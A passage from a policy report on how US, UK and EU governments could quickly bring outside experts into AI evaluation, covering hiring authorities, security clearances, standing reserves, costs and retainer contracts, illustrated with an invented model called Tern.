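Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, a federal agency can borrow staff from a state or local government, a university, a federally funded research centre or certain nonprofits. The borrowed person keeps a job at their home organisation. The two organisations agree on who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. A charity can also fund the loan by paying the lender, LawAI notes. An evaluator from METR could therefore work at CAISI on full METR pay, at no cost to CAISI.

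A loan can last two years, and the parties can extend it for two more, according to *Part 334—Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The borrowed person can work intermittently, meaning only when the agency calls, which suits an emergency. They may lead a project but not act as a supervisor, for example by writing a federal employee's annual review.

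The main drawback of the IPA is that companies cannot take part, so agencies cannot use it to borrow someone from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also excludes independent researchers, who have no employer to lend them. The person must have spent at least 90 days in a career job with the lender. OPM also excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants, which rules out many doctoral students who would otherwise be good candidates. A nonprofit must show that its main functions include providing research, advice or similar services to governments or universities. LawAI expects METR to qualify, along with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

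These loans typically take three to six months to arrange, and sometimes a year, because agencies must certify each new lender and negotiate a written agreement with it. They do not need OPM's approval. LawAI thinks that lawyers in a hurry could settle one agreement in days, but several at once might take two weeks or more.

An agency cannot certify a nonprofit until there is a specific person to borrow from it. After that, the certification is permanent and other agencies can accept it. Borrowing one METR evaluator for a small project before an emergency would therefore make it quicker to borrow more during one. Federally funded research centres on the National Science Foundation's list are already eligible.

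A signed agreement does not guarantee that the person will come. Under the rules, either side can end a loan at any time, though it should give 30 days' notice where possible. One expert told LawAI that academics can struggle to get leave for this kind of service even in normal times.

### Expert and consultant appointments

Section 3109 of title 5 of the US Code lets nearly all agencies appoint experts and consultants, regardless of who usually employs them. This makes it the simplest way to bring in an independent researcher or someone from an AI company. *5 C.F.R. Part 304—Expert and Consultant Appointments* defines a consultant as someone who gives advice, and an expert as someone who does work that calls for skills superior to those of others in the same field. An agency can employ either with no time limit, as long as they work only intermittently.

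The pay is low by the standards of AI. The ceiling is the top base rate on the main federal pay scale, about $163,000 a year in 2025. OPM's *Expert and Consultant Pay* explains how to turn the annual rate into a daily one:

$163,000 ÷ 2,087 hours × 8 hours ≈ $625 a day.

METR's highest-paid researchers earn about three times as much. An expert can instead agree in writing beforehand to work unpaid, and their usual employer may then keep paying them.

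The biggest problem is that an agency must not use these appointments for work that its regular employees do, or to cover staff shortages. CAISI's regular employees test frontier models, and CAISI would be short of staff after a capability jump. Its lawyers could probably approve a specialist in substation controls to design a new test for Tern. The regulation gives a similar example of a specialist who applies new methods to find bacteria on products. The lawyers would find it harder to approve an extra engineer to run CAISI's standard hacking tests.

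Agencies also have to review each appointment. The Justice Department (DOJ, 2000) told its offices to certify that nobody in the department could provide the service, describe the person's superior qualifications and explain why the position was necessary. Preparing this paperwork for one expert might take a day or two, but preparing it for twenty at once could overwhelm an office that rarely does it. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had only nine unpaid experts in fiscal 2021 and two in each of the previous two years.

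### Schedule A

Schedule A lists federal jobs, such as chaplain and lawyer, for which the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) considers the usual competitive selection impractical. Two entries are especially useful for bringing in evaluators, and eCFR's *Part 213—Excepted Service* gives the terms of both.

The first is for a "critical hiring need". An agency can appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment for up to 30 more if the work is essential. Nobody may serve the same agency this way for more than 60 days in any 12 months. OPM lists it in *What hiring flexibilities are available for agencies to quickly staff critical positions* among the routes that do not need OPM's approval. In 2021 OPM recommended it to agencies for "when you just need to get something done". The person can do the same work as regular staff, so CAISI could hire the extra engineer this way. Schedule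 A hiring usually takes weeks or months, but LawAI thinks an agency could complete a critical-need appointment in a couple of weeks, or perhaps days.

The other entry covers university faculty with special qualifications, who may serve up to 130 working days a year. The same limit applies to special government employees, who serve under somewhat lighter ethics rules. Unlike an IPA loan, a faculty appointment does not require an agreement with the university, though it is sensible for the professor to ask the university first.

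A less specific entry allows agencies to employ scientific and technical experts "for consultation purposes". It resembles section 3109 but, as LawAI points out, does not rule out work that regular employees also do. An agency can keep these experts indefinitely if they work intermittently and for less than half of each year. Up to 120 days of training after their first appointment, and two weeks a year after that, do not count toward this limit. That would be more than enough time to learn CAISI's tools. A cautious lawyer might still object that running tests is not consultation.

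Agencies pay Schedule A staff on the normal federal scale, with no general option to waive pay or share the cost with an outside employer.

| | IPA loan | Expert or consultant | Schedule A: critical need | Schedule A: faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can come? | Staff of universities, research centres and some nonprofits | Anyone with the skills | Anyone with the skills | University faculty |
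| How fast? | Usually 3–6 months | Possibly fast, but internal reviews cause delay | Days or weeks at best | Weeks or months |
| Who pays? | Agency, lender or both | Agency, or nobody if the expert waives pay | Agency | Agency |
| What work? | Almost any, except supervising | Not the work of regular staff | Any critical need | Scientific, professional or analytical |
| For how long? | 2 years, plus 2 more | No limit if intermittent | 30 days, plus 30 more | 130 working days a year |
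| Can the person wait on call? | Yes | Yes | No, because the 30 days would run out | Yes |

The critical-need appointment is the fastest of the four to arrange, but it is the only one an agency cannot keep on standby. For people it can identify in advance, CAISI would do better with a faculty appointment for a professor, an intermittent loan for someone at METR, and an expert appointment for a company engineer or independent researcher. It could save the critical-need appointment for people it did not expect to need.

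Former CAISI staff may be even easier to bring in. OPM lists rehiring former federal employees among its quick hiring routes, although not everyone who has worked at CAISI will be eligible.

### Security clearances

Experts hired through these appointments still need a security clearance to see classified information, and investigators must first interview their relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours. LawAI reports that a Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. An agency pays more than $5,000 for a person's first Top Secret clearance.

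Security clearances for 100 outside experts would cost about $500,000, slightly more than one extra CAISI employee costs for a year. The main constraint is probably the number of investigators, and LawAI recommends funding more of them.

Agencies can grant an interim clearance after an initial review of a person's paperwork, so that the person can start work while the full investigation continues. This can save several months. One of LawAI's interviewees said the Defense Department had recently begun issuing interim clearances within days or weeks. But some agencies rarely grant them, and others restrict the holder's work so heavily that the clearance is of little use. An official planning to rely on interim clearances should find out beforehand what an evaluator holding one would be allowed to see.

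People who already hold a clearance may also have to wait. Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances, but they interpret the standards differently, and a transfer can take weeks or months even when the clearance is higher than the new job requires. Transfers are sometimes harder for contractors' staff than for federal employees. An expert from a national laboratory with a Top Secret clearance might therefore be unable to start at CAISI on the day they are called. Contractors' clearances also lapse after more than 24 months without access to classified information, so an agency has to give its on-call experts access at least that often.

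Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, although agencies can sometimes give other people limited access to classified information. Schedule A allows an agency to hire a non-citizen when no qualified citizen is available, usually with OPM's prior approval. An agency could hire a foreign evaluator this way for the unclassified tests of Tern, but it would be wise to get OPM's answer before the emergency.

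Past drug use is another obstacle, especially for people in Silicon Valley. Agencies often disqualify anyone who has used an illegal drug in the year before applying, including marijuana, which remains illegal under federal law even though most states allow it in some form. National guidelines tell officials to consider the whole person and set no fixed period, so some agencies overlook drug use from several years ago while others tolerate almost none. LawAI suggests shorter periods and a standard waiver for people whose skills the government urgently needs. Federal law would still prohibit clearances for addicts and current users. Even without changing the rules, agencies could publish how they apply them, so that experts with some past use would know whether it was worth applying.

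### Starting before or after the call

In this invented example, CAISI wants help from a professor who specialises in attacks on industrial controls. The middle column of the table below shows what happens if CAISI starts a critical-need appointment after hearing about Tern. In the last column, the professor already has a faculty appointment, a Top Secret clearance and a working CAISI laptop. The waiting times fit LawAI's estimates: two weeks for a critical-need appointment, three weeks for equipment and accounts, and at least three months for a Secret clearance.

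| Day | Appointment begun after the call | Appointment completed the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Thursday) | Tern's maker calls in the evening | CAISI phones the professor that night |
| 1 (Friday) | CAISI chooses a route and sends forms | An ethics official confirms that the professor has no stake in Tern's maker; testing begins |
| 2–3 (weekend) | The professor fills in forms | The professor helps to rerun the attacks |
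| 4 (Monday) | Officials decide without the professor | The professor helps to brief officials |
| 14 | The appointment starts | Tests on better-defended networks continue |
| 21 | Tern's planned release date | The team delivers a usable assessment |
| 35 | Accounts and equipment are ready | The professor is back at the university |
| 74 | The 60-day limit ends the appointment | |
| 90 or later | A Secret clearance arrives | |

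In the middle column, the professor gets 39 days of useful work, all without access to secrets, because the clearance arrives after the appointment has ended. Shortening the waits would help only a little. If CAISI halved every wait, the accounts would be ready on about day 18, three days before the planned release.

The prepared appointment could still fail. The university might object, the professor might be abroad, or Tern's maker might take a week to provide access to the model. Nobody can finish the ethics check in advance either, because nobody knows which company's model is involved until the call. But unlike a background investigation, these are problems a few people can work on over a weekend.

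### Proposed changes

LawAI wants Congress to create a hiring authority specifically for AI security experts in a crisis. Personnel officers would no longer have to choose among flawed existing routes. They could hire from companies without arguing over which work belongs to regular staff, and Congress could lift the pay ceiling. The law could be only a sentence or two long, like the one that lets the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts. The U.S. Code also lets the FBI re-employ up to 500 former staff in emergencies, normally for no more than 180 days per emergency.

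OPM could act sooner, without a vote in Congress, by adding AI evaluators to Schedule A. It could not offer higher pay that way, but it could allow intermittent work and make clear that outsiders may do the same tests as regular staff. Both matter more than pay to someone serving ten days a year.

The America First Policy Institute proposes a programme called "Highly Qualified AI Experts", modelled on an authority the Pentagon has had since 2003. The programme would let agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 experts without the normal federal procedures and pay them more than the usual scale allows. Twenty people would be a large addition to CAISI, and higher pay would help most in attracting people for a year or more. The programme would not speed up security clearances, so it would help in an emergency only if agencies had already filled the places.

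Another proposal would open IPA loans to companies. Congress allowed something similar in 2002, when it let agencies and companies exchange information technology staff, but no new exchange could begin after five years. The Defense Department has its own exchange programmes, and both LawAI and the America First Policy Institute see one of them, the Public-Private Talent Exchange, as a model for the rest of the government.

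A separate Defense Department pilot for cyber and technology staff shows how hard it would be to write rules for staff loans. Each loan must last at least three months, and no more than 50 people can take part at once. As the law stood in June 2025, no new loan could start after 31 December 2026. Company staff may keep their company's pay, but they may not see trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. Almost anything about an unreleased model would be valuable to a rival AI company, so if Congress copied that rule, an engineer from a rival could hardly test Tern.

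Opening the IPA would also achieve less than it seems, because agencies can already appoint company staff as unpaid experts while their employers keep paying them. The main gain would be that these experts could do the work of regular employees, and OPM could allow that through Schedule A.

In June 2026 Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a privately run programme to find experienced technical and policy staff and place them quickly in federal offices. LawAI found that government hiring managers often know too little about AI to judge candidates quickly, and such a programme can make up for that. Fellows still need a legal route into an agency, such as the Schedule A entry for fellowships of up to four years. They also need clearances for secret work.

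*Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US Tech Force, the government's own recruitment programme, had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026. OPM had announced cohorts of 1,000 people, to serve for one or two years. These recruits could strengthen the teams that receive outside experts, but most will be working on ordinary government technology when a jump in AI capability occurs.

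### The case for the present limits

Many of these restrictions exist because agencies have misused quick appointments. In 1991 GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reported that OPM was worried about agencies appointing "experts" to permanent full-time jobs, giving them work that regular staff could do equally well, or using the appointments to avoid competition for jobs. OPM called improper appointments illegal, wasteful and damaging to the morale of career employees. Three decades later, an inspector general audited the Federal Trade Commission's unpaid experts and found that the commission had no documented process for finding or choosing them.

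Competition also makes it harder for politicians to choose assessors who will say what they want to hear. This is a real risk in AI, since in 2026 the White House removed a CAISI director after four days. If officials could appoint anyone overnight, they could pick a critic or a friend of Tern's maker and call the result an independent assessment.

The ban on loans from companies protects agencies from outside influence. Without it, a borrowed engineer might see plans for regulation or steer a contract towards their employer. Senator Chuck Grassley once opened a review of privately employed people serving in government roles. LawAI argues that a short technical assignment gives less opportunity for such influence than a two-year policy job. It suggests time limits, reports to Congress and a ban on policy work. It is wary of limiting a new authority to declared emergencies, because agencies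 might stretch the definition of an emergency and could not recruit anyone before one was declared.

Clearances matter in a case like Tern because the team would learn how to attack substations and which ones were vulnerable, and a hostile government would pay well for that information. The time saved by skipping the investigation would not be worth the risk.

The America First Policy Institute argues that rules written to prevent favouritism now mostly cause delay. That is fair for appointments that begin only after an emergency has started. But most of the checks would do no harm if agencies completed them months earlier, which they can do without a new law. The ban on experts doing regular staff work could still keep a fully vetted evaluator away from the most useful tests. It is the restriction most worth changing, perhaps with a yearly limit on days worked and a public list of appointees.

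### The United Kingdom

British law is more flexible about where experts come from. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must normally choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, allows exceptions. A department with a short-term need can appoint someone without a competition, normally for up to two years. It can also take someone on secondment for a similar period while their employer keeps their post open. Only very senior appointments under these exceptions need the commission's approval.

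The American IPA doesn't cover company staff, but British departments can take secondees from companies as well as universities and charities. Britain also has no equivalent of the American ban on experts doing regular staff work, so a department could bring in a security company's engineer to run the same tests on Tern as its own evaluators. The department would still have to deal with the engineer's conflicts of interest, and the employer could refuse to release the engineer.

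Vetting is the slower part of bringing in an expert. Every UK civil servant goes through a baseline check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record, which is enough for much unclassified testing. A Security Check, needed for regular access to secret material, usually takes weeks. Developed Vetting, needed for regular access to top secret material, includes a long interview and a close review of the person's finances, and usually takes months.

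Foreign nationals can pass vetting, although the government reserves some posts for British citizens. Vetting officers generally want applicants to have lived in Britain for several years, so that there is a record to check. This could exclude a British researcher who has just returned from ten years in San Francisco, while a French researcher who has lived in London for a decade might pass.

### The European Union

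The European Commission has three main ways to bring in outsiders.

Seconded national experts come mostly from the governments of member countries. Their employers keep paying their salaries, and the Commission usually adds a daily allowance. A secondment normally lasts six months to two years, and the Commission can extend it to four. This works well for borrowing an evaluator from a national AI institute for a long project, but the minimum period and the need for the employer's agreement make it a poor fit for urgent work lasting a few days.

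Contract agents are temporary staff whom the Commission employs directly. Its AI Office hired technology specialists on these contracts when it began recruiting in 2024. Candidates normally have to be EU citizens and go through a selection procedure, so the Commission can use this route to build a core team but not to bring in many experts quickly.

Special advisers are the closest European equivalent of American experts and consultants. The EU's staff rules let an institution hire someone with exceptional qualifications who has another job, on a renewable contract of up to two years. The Commission could therefore sign up an evaluator in advance and ask for a few days' work when needed. It has mostly used special advisers for high-level advice to commissioners, so it would have to adapt the role for people who run tests. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also appoint independent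 experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf.

The Commission cannot carry out background investigations for secret work, so it depends on national security authorities, usually in each expert's own country, to do them. A team of five evaluators from five countries might therefore have to wait for five authorities, and the whole team could not see the same evidence until the slowest one had finished.

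## Would a standing reserve of outside experts work?

A reserve is a list of outside experts whom a government has vetted and trained in advance. They keep their ordinary jobs until the government calls them. A reserve could put evaluators to work on a model like Tern within a day or two, since the slow paperwork would already be done. But the American record is discouraging, because officials have found it fairly easy to interest people in joining and much harder to keep them trained, reachable and available.

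### How a reserve operates

The office that runs the reserve first decides which skills an emergency might require and recruits people who have them. It sponsors recruits for security clearances, appoints them as intermittent employees, and issues them laptops and accounts. These steps take months, but they happen before an emergency, so they don't delay the assessment. Members then come in for a few days a year to learn the core team's tools.

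When Tern's maker calls, an authorized official activates the reserve. A duty officer phones the members in the right field, and an ethics official checks whether any of them has a stake in the company. Members who can serve start the next morning, on government pay or on their usual salary if their employer agrees. When the work is over, the office ends their access to secret material and they go back to their jobs.

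US law protects the jobs of military reservists while they serve. In 2022 Congress gave similar protection to the on-call disaster workers of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). OPM could set up an AI reserve without Congress, but it could not protect its members' jobs in this way.

### The National AI Reserve Corps

The most detailed plan is LawAI's National AI Reserve Corps. Its members would include independent researchers and people from AI companies, federally funded research centres, universities and nonprofits. They would serve as special government employees for up to 130 days a year. One programme office, perhaps under a "National AI Incident Coordinator", would recruit them, arrange their clearances and ethics checks, and assign them when agencies asked for help. Agencies would then have less reason to compete for the same few people.

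LawAI suggests that the government could pay members on the ordinary federal scale, or that Congress could allow a capped stipend or higher rates. It also wants employers to make up any lost pay where the law allows, including by continuing to award shares. Members would lose less money, but they would keep acquiring a financial interest in their employer while working for the government.

Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failure. Members come from different organisations, have rarely worked together and may not know who is in charge. LawAI therefore suggests exercises perhaps twice a year. Members and agency staff would work through a technical simulation of a crisis, then go over the results with officials and revise the government's response plans. The exercises could take place alongside big AI conferences, which many members would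 attend anyway.

LawAI compares four possible hosts without choosing one.

| Host | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige; has housed technology teams before | Little capacity to run operations; priorities change with each administration |
| Energy Department | Many scientists; long experience of working with universities and companies | Emergency response is not its main job |
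| Homeland Security | Legal powers for emergencies; experience with surge staff | Busy with other priorities; poor reputation among some AI researchers |
| NIST | Houses CAISI, which knows the subject and the experts | Small budget, many duties, little crisis experience |

The White House option is prestigious but now looks risky. LawAI's example of a technology team there is the US Digital Service, which President Trump turned into the home of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, in January 2025. Several researchers at frontier AI companies told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a programme sponsored by Homeland Security.

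NIST is the best choice for assessing a new model. The members would join CAISI's evaluators and use its tests, and it is easier to give NIST more money than to build a second evaluation team elsewhere. A larger agency could still handle the payroll and clearances, as long as CAISI chose and trained the members.

### The official Strategic Reserve

The US government has started on its own reserve. Section 5(b) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. That wording is weak because OPM could comply by starting to plan, and the memorandum sets no date by which the reserve must exist.

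On 1 December OPM briefly put a draft recruitment website online. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises a report by The Washington Sun, which obtained screenshots. A spokesperson said staff had published the draft by mistake but that it reflected the president's order. Two months after the deadline, no one had announced any members of the reserve.

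The memorandum does not mention the reserve's size, its members' pay, the ethics rules or who can activate it. The draft website gave some of these details. Members would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies. They would probably be special government employees, and the role seems to be unpaid. They would not advise on matters connected to their own employers, and OPM was still working out the detailed conflict rules with ethics officials. Conflicts of interest are a sensitive subject because ethics groups had already questioned the Army Reserve's recruitment of technology executives, according to *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026).

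Applicants would also have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold the clearances, most recruits will probably come from defence contractors and research centres, and few from the companies that build frontier models. That would fit poorly with the promise of "top non-governmental experts" in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

It is also unclear whether members would assess new models at all. According to the draft website, they would help leaders understand "where advanced models are reliable, where they fail". That kind of evaluation suits a model the Defense Department wants to use, but finding out what an attacker could do with Tern is a different job. Under the memorandum, OPM is to work with Homeland Security and consult the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, among others. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, is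 not on the list. Unless OPM brings CAISI in anyway, the government could end up with a reserve of cleared AI experts who have never used its main evaluation tools.

### A Tech Force Reserve

A second reserve could draw on the US Tech Force, the government's recruitment programme for engineers. A Tech Force Reserve would keep members on call after their one or two years of service. They would already know how an agency works, and some would have security clearances.

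A reserve could be large by federal standards. If one in five of the US Tech Force's 500 or so engineers joined, it would have about 100 members. For comparison, LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year and that the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 group.

However, the Tech Force mainly recruits people early in their careers, and few will have tested a frontier model. They could help set up test networks and read records of runs, but most could not lead elicitation or design a new test. Few will finish their service before 2027, so this reserve could not help with a jump this winter.

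### What happened to earlier reserves

In 1956, President Eisenhower created a reserve of outside experts called the National Defense Executive Reserve. It was a list of business executives who would take up senior federal posts if a war forced the government to direct the economy. The Strategic Reserve, which Small Wars Journal (2026) calls "novel and untested", is new in its focus on AI.

GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983) reports that by 1982 the programme had 1,954 members, down from 2,492 three years earlier, against a goal of 10,000. Only 5 of its 15 units were fully operational, and only 4 had told members both where to report and what job they would do. FEMA ran the programme but could not order other agencies to take part. The reserve was shorter of organisers than of volunteers. A recruitment drive in late 1982 attracted as many as 2,000 responses, but by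 February 1983 none of the respondents had become members.

No president appears to have called up the executive reserve in a real emergency. FEMA (1994) was still proposing guidance on how agencies should recruit and train members, and the units later lapsed. Agencies had little reason to spend time on the reserve without the kind of war it was built for.

The executive reserve is coming back. The Department of War's *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)* page invites senior civilians to express interest in joining. A bill would go further and require units at the Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security Departments within 180 days of final rules, according to Congress Docket's *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes*. A House committee also approved a revision of the underlying law, the Defense Production Act, 41 to 0 in April 2026, according to the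 Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

A Commerce unit could support CAISI, and the bill would settle the conflict-of-interest rules in advance. But the bill would allow activation only in a national defence emergency, and the president would have to make the decision personally. For Tern, officials would have to convince the president that there was an emergency before they could call in the experts best able to judge whether there was one.

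The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, proposed a civilian digital reserve in 2021. Reservists would have worked for the government for at least 38 days a year, roughly the commitment of a part-time soldier. That would keep them in practice, but it would take them away from their employers for more than seven working weeks a year. Members of Congress introduced a lighter version, with 30 days a year for three years, in 2021 and again in 2023. Neither bill became law, so the reserve never had any members.

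Homeland Security's Surge Capacity Force has done much better. Congress provided for it in 2006, after the slow federal response to Hurricane Katrina, so that FEMA could borrow employees from the rest of the department. More than 1,000 people deployed after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Several thousand deployed for the 2017 hurricanes, when FEMA also borrowed employees from other departments for the first time.

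The force has lasted partly because FEMA needs it for hurricanes, which come every year. Its members are also already federal employees, with pay, background checks and ethics rules in place. In 2017 many of them received short training at a FEMA centre in Alabama on their way to the disaster. That may be enough to help survivors apply for aid, but it would not prepare anyone to test a frontier model.

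Even a large emergency workforce can run short when disasters overlap. In autumn 2024, two hurricanes struck less than two weeks apart, and FEMA deployed a record 13,500 employees, which strained its capacity, according to GAO (2026). A reserve of AI experts could face the same problem if two companies reported capability jumps in the same month.

Estonia has the most encouraging example of a reserve of outside specialists. In 2007, a wave of cyberattacks hit its banks, newspapers and government websites, and computer specialists from private companies helped defend them. The country later organised such volunteers into a cyber unit of the Defence League, a long-established volunteer force that supports the army. By most accounts, the unit has a few hundred members, who train in their spare time and take part in national and NATO exercises. Public sources cover these exercises much more than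 real emergencies, so the unit is better evidence that volunteers will keep taking part than that they perform well in a crisis.

Estonia's unit had several advantages. It gained legal status and an organisational home by joining the Defence League, and its members had seen the threat for themselves. Estonia is also so small that many of its specialists already know one another. An American reserve could get a similar legal and organisational base by joining an existing body such as CAISI, but it would have to do much more to introduce its members to each other.

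### Could a new reserve keep its members ready?

The most serious objection is that employers will refuse to release people when the government needs them. A job-protection law would give members the right to leave and come back, but an engineer who left when the company most needed them might still be passed over for the next promotion. Recruiting only two or three people from each employer would help, since none would lose a whole team. LawAI suggests offering employers public recognition, modest financial support or tax incentives in return, and points out that staff would come back with clearances and experience of a crisis.

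Critics also worry that AI skills go out of date quickly. This is more of a problem for permanent staff than for reservists, who work with current models in their ordinary jobs, but it does affect reservists who become managers or move to another field. Appointments to the National Defense Executive Reserve lasted three years before renewal. For an AI reserve, one year would be more sensible, with a short practical test at each renewal.

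Lists of members go out of date too. In 1982 FEMA's database listed 242 reservists at the Transportation Department, while the department's own records listed 435. Many entries lacked a member's location, skills or current status. The Army had similar trouble with its Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of about 227,000 trained soldiers. GAO's *Personnel Problems May Hamper Army's Individual Ready Reserve in Wartime* (1983) found that the Army lacked current addresses for many of them and had no scientific basis for its estimate of how many would report for duty.

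A government with a reserve of 100 experts could phone every member four times a year, without warning, and ask whether they could start the next day. This would cost little, and after a year the government could estimate turnout from the members' answers rather than guess.

Poor attendance at exercises is harder to fix. Only 3 of the executive reserve's 15 units held regular annual training, and no more than about half of their members attended. The Bureau of Mines held its sessions at meetings of the American Mining Congress. Nearly all its reservists went to those meetings, but only about a third of them attended the reserve's session. LawAI's plan to hold exercises alongside AI conferences could fail in the same way.

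When the Navy's sealift unit held orientation meetings and intensive small-group training as part of a worldwide military exercise, about two-thirds of its members took part. This is only one case, but it suggests that people are more likely to come when the work seems real. The executive reserve also made members or their companies pay their expenses, which probably discouraged attendance. An AI reserve could pay for members' time and travel, and have them spend most of their training days on CAISI's ordinary evaluations of new models. Members would learn the tools, and CAISI would get some useful work done. They would still need an occasional crisis exercise to learn who gives the orders.

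Members would also get to know one another by working together on real evaluations. CAISI could put them in fixed teams of four or five, each led by a permanent evaluator who already knew what its members could do. This would require enough permanent evaluators to lead the teams, and with its present staff CAISI could hardly lead 20 of them while doing its own work. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about the official reserve in Wolfram's article, where she calls outside advisers a "band aid" for agencies that lack skilled staff.

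### What 100 members would cost

The following estimate assumes that members train for 10 days a year, at the $625 a day that the government can pay experts. It also assumes that 20 members leave each year and their replacements need new clearances. For each member of the permanent office, it uses the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year for a CAISI employee. The costs of travel, equipment and exercises are guesses.

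| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent office, including trainers | 6 × $350,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Members' pay for training | 100 × 10 days × $625 | $625,000 |
| Exercises and computing power | Lump sum | $500,000 |
| Travel | 100 × 2 trips × $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Laptops and accounts | 100 × $3,000 | $300,000 |
| New clearances | 20 × $5,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **$4,025,000** |

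The first year would cost about $400,000 more, because all 100 members would need clearances. Calling up 25 people for 20 days would add $312,500 in pay. Making the role unpaid, as the official reserve seems to plan, would save only about 15% of the yearly total, and the training that members missed as a result might be worth more than the savings.

The total comes to about $40,000 per member. The National Defense Executive Reserve cost $1,127,000 in 1982, or about $577 per member (roughly $2,000 in today's money). Almost all of that went to staff salaries. A reserve on that budget could keep a list of names but not train anyone to use CAISI's tests.

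The same $4 million a year would pay for about nine more permanent staff at CAISI, at roughly $454,000 each once contractors, computing power and other costs are included. Which option is faster depends on how many reservists turn up. If all 100 are cleared citizens and the earlier shares hold for field (30%), financial interests (50%) and release by employers (40%), only six would arrive. In the hypothetical evaluation that takes ten insiders 24 days, the options compare as follows:

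| Added to a core team of 10 | Days |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 |
| 6 trained reservists | 17.1 |
| 12 reservists, half of them untrained | 15.6 |
| 9 permanent evaluators | 14.5 |
| 12 trained reservists | 13.8 |

If employers released 80% of eligible reservists instead of 40%, twelve would arrive, so job protection and written agreements with employers matter a great deal. Even then, the reserve would outperform the nine permanent evaluators only if its members had kept up their training. The permanent staff would also be working for the rest of the year.

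The comparison leaves out the reserve's main advantage, which is its range of expertise. A reserve can include specialists in substation controls, virology, chemistry and every other field that a jump might affect, which a permanent staff of nine evaluators cannot. However, spreading 100 members across ten fields would leave only ten in each. If half of those ten had no financial conflicts and employers released 80% of that half, four would come. They would not shorten the evaluation of Tern by much, but they might be the only people on the team who could tell whether its attack would shut down a real substation.

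## Can independent evaluators and university laboratories be kept on retainer?

Governments already pay outside organisations to build tests and evaluate AI models. Some of these contracts could be changed into retainers, which are standing agreements to supply work at short notice. The hard part is making sure a team comes within days, because the few organisations with the right people also work for AI companies and for more than one government.

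### What an organisation adds

A reserve supplies individuals who may never have worked together. METR or SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, could instead send a team whose members already know one another's strengths. The team would bring its own test software, so it could start without learning CAISI's tools, and its results would be a useful check on CAISI's. Its manager could find a replacement if someone fell ill.

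A contract also avoids some legal obstacles. LawAI notes that the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees generally don't cover contractors' staff, though agencies must still prevent suppliers from using the work to gain an unfair advantage in later contracts. One of those rules for federal employees deters university researchers. MIT's lawyers tell staff that if they work on a matter as special government employees, they cannot work on it when they return to MIT. A contract with the researcher's laboratory should avoid that problem.

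### The terms of a retainer

LawAI suggests "zero-hour" contracts, in which experts get their clearances and badges in advance but bill only for the hours they work. This deals with the paperwork, but an organisation that is paid nothing while it waits has little reason to keep staff available. A firmer agreement for a case like Tern might include the following terms (the numbers are illustrative).

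| Term | What it might require |
|---|---|
| Response time | Two evaluators start within 12 hours and four more within 48 |
| Named staff | A list of ten people with current clearances, updated every three months |
| Exclusivity | Nobody on the team has worked for the model's developer in the past six months |
| Priority | Government work comes before company clients' work for up to 20 days |
| Confidentiality | Only the team and named officials see the attacks and the vulnerable sites |
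| Publication | The government may delay a paper for 90 days and remove attack details, but may not change the findings |
| Liability | The government pays for damage from tests it approved, unless the evaluators were careless |
| Drill | One paid exercise a year, without warning, on a real model |

A ban on all work for AI companies would exclude many of the people who know the latest models, so the exclusivity term covers only the developer of the model being tested. But METR and Apollo Research both signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so a government that needed to test an OpenAI model might still have to use another evaluator. It would therefore need retainers with at least two organisations in each field.

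The priority term works only if the evaluator's contracts with companies let it set those companies' work aside. The US government may be able to insist on priority under the Defense Production Act, which includes a power to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. LawAI lists the act's contracting powers among the subjects that need more study.

Publication matters most to universities. American universities usually refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto a paper, partly because the export-control exemption for basic research depends on the freedom to publish. A university laboratory is therefore better suited to unclassified tasks, such as building a mock substation network, than to work on Tern's actual attacks. CAISI can also bring in a single professor as a guest researcher.

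British officials already use some of these terms. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) sets out a contract between UK AISI's parent department and Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organisation, for a private set of hacking tests. The contract names key staff, requires weekly meetings and treats two missed milestones in a month as a critical failure. The department normally asks for £5 million of employers' liability insurance but accepted $2 million of cover from this supplier. Such insurance covers injuries to the supplier's staff, so it would not cover the damage if an evaluator leaked a working attack.

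The contract also let either side leave at a month's notice, because delays in signing it had pushed some of the work into the next budget year. A month's notice is reasonable for building tests, but an evaluator would need a longer commitment to hire a standby team.

### How American agencies could buy help

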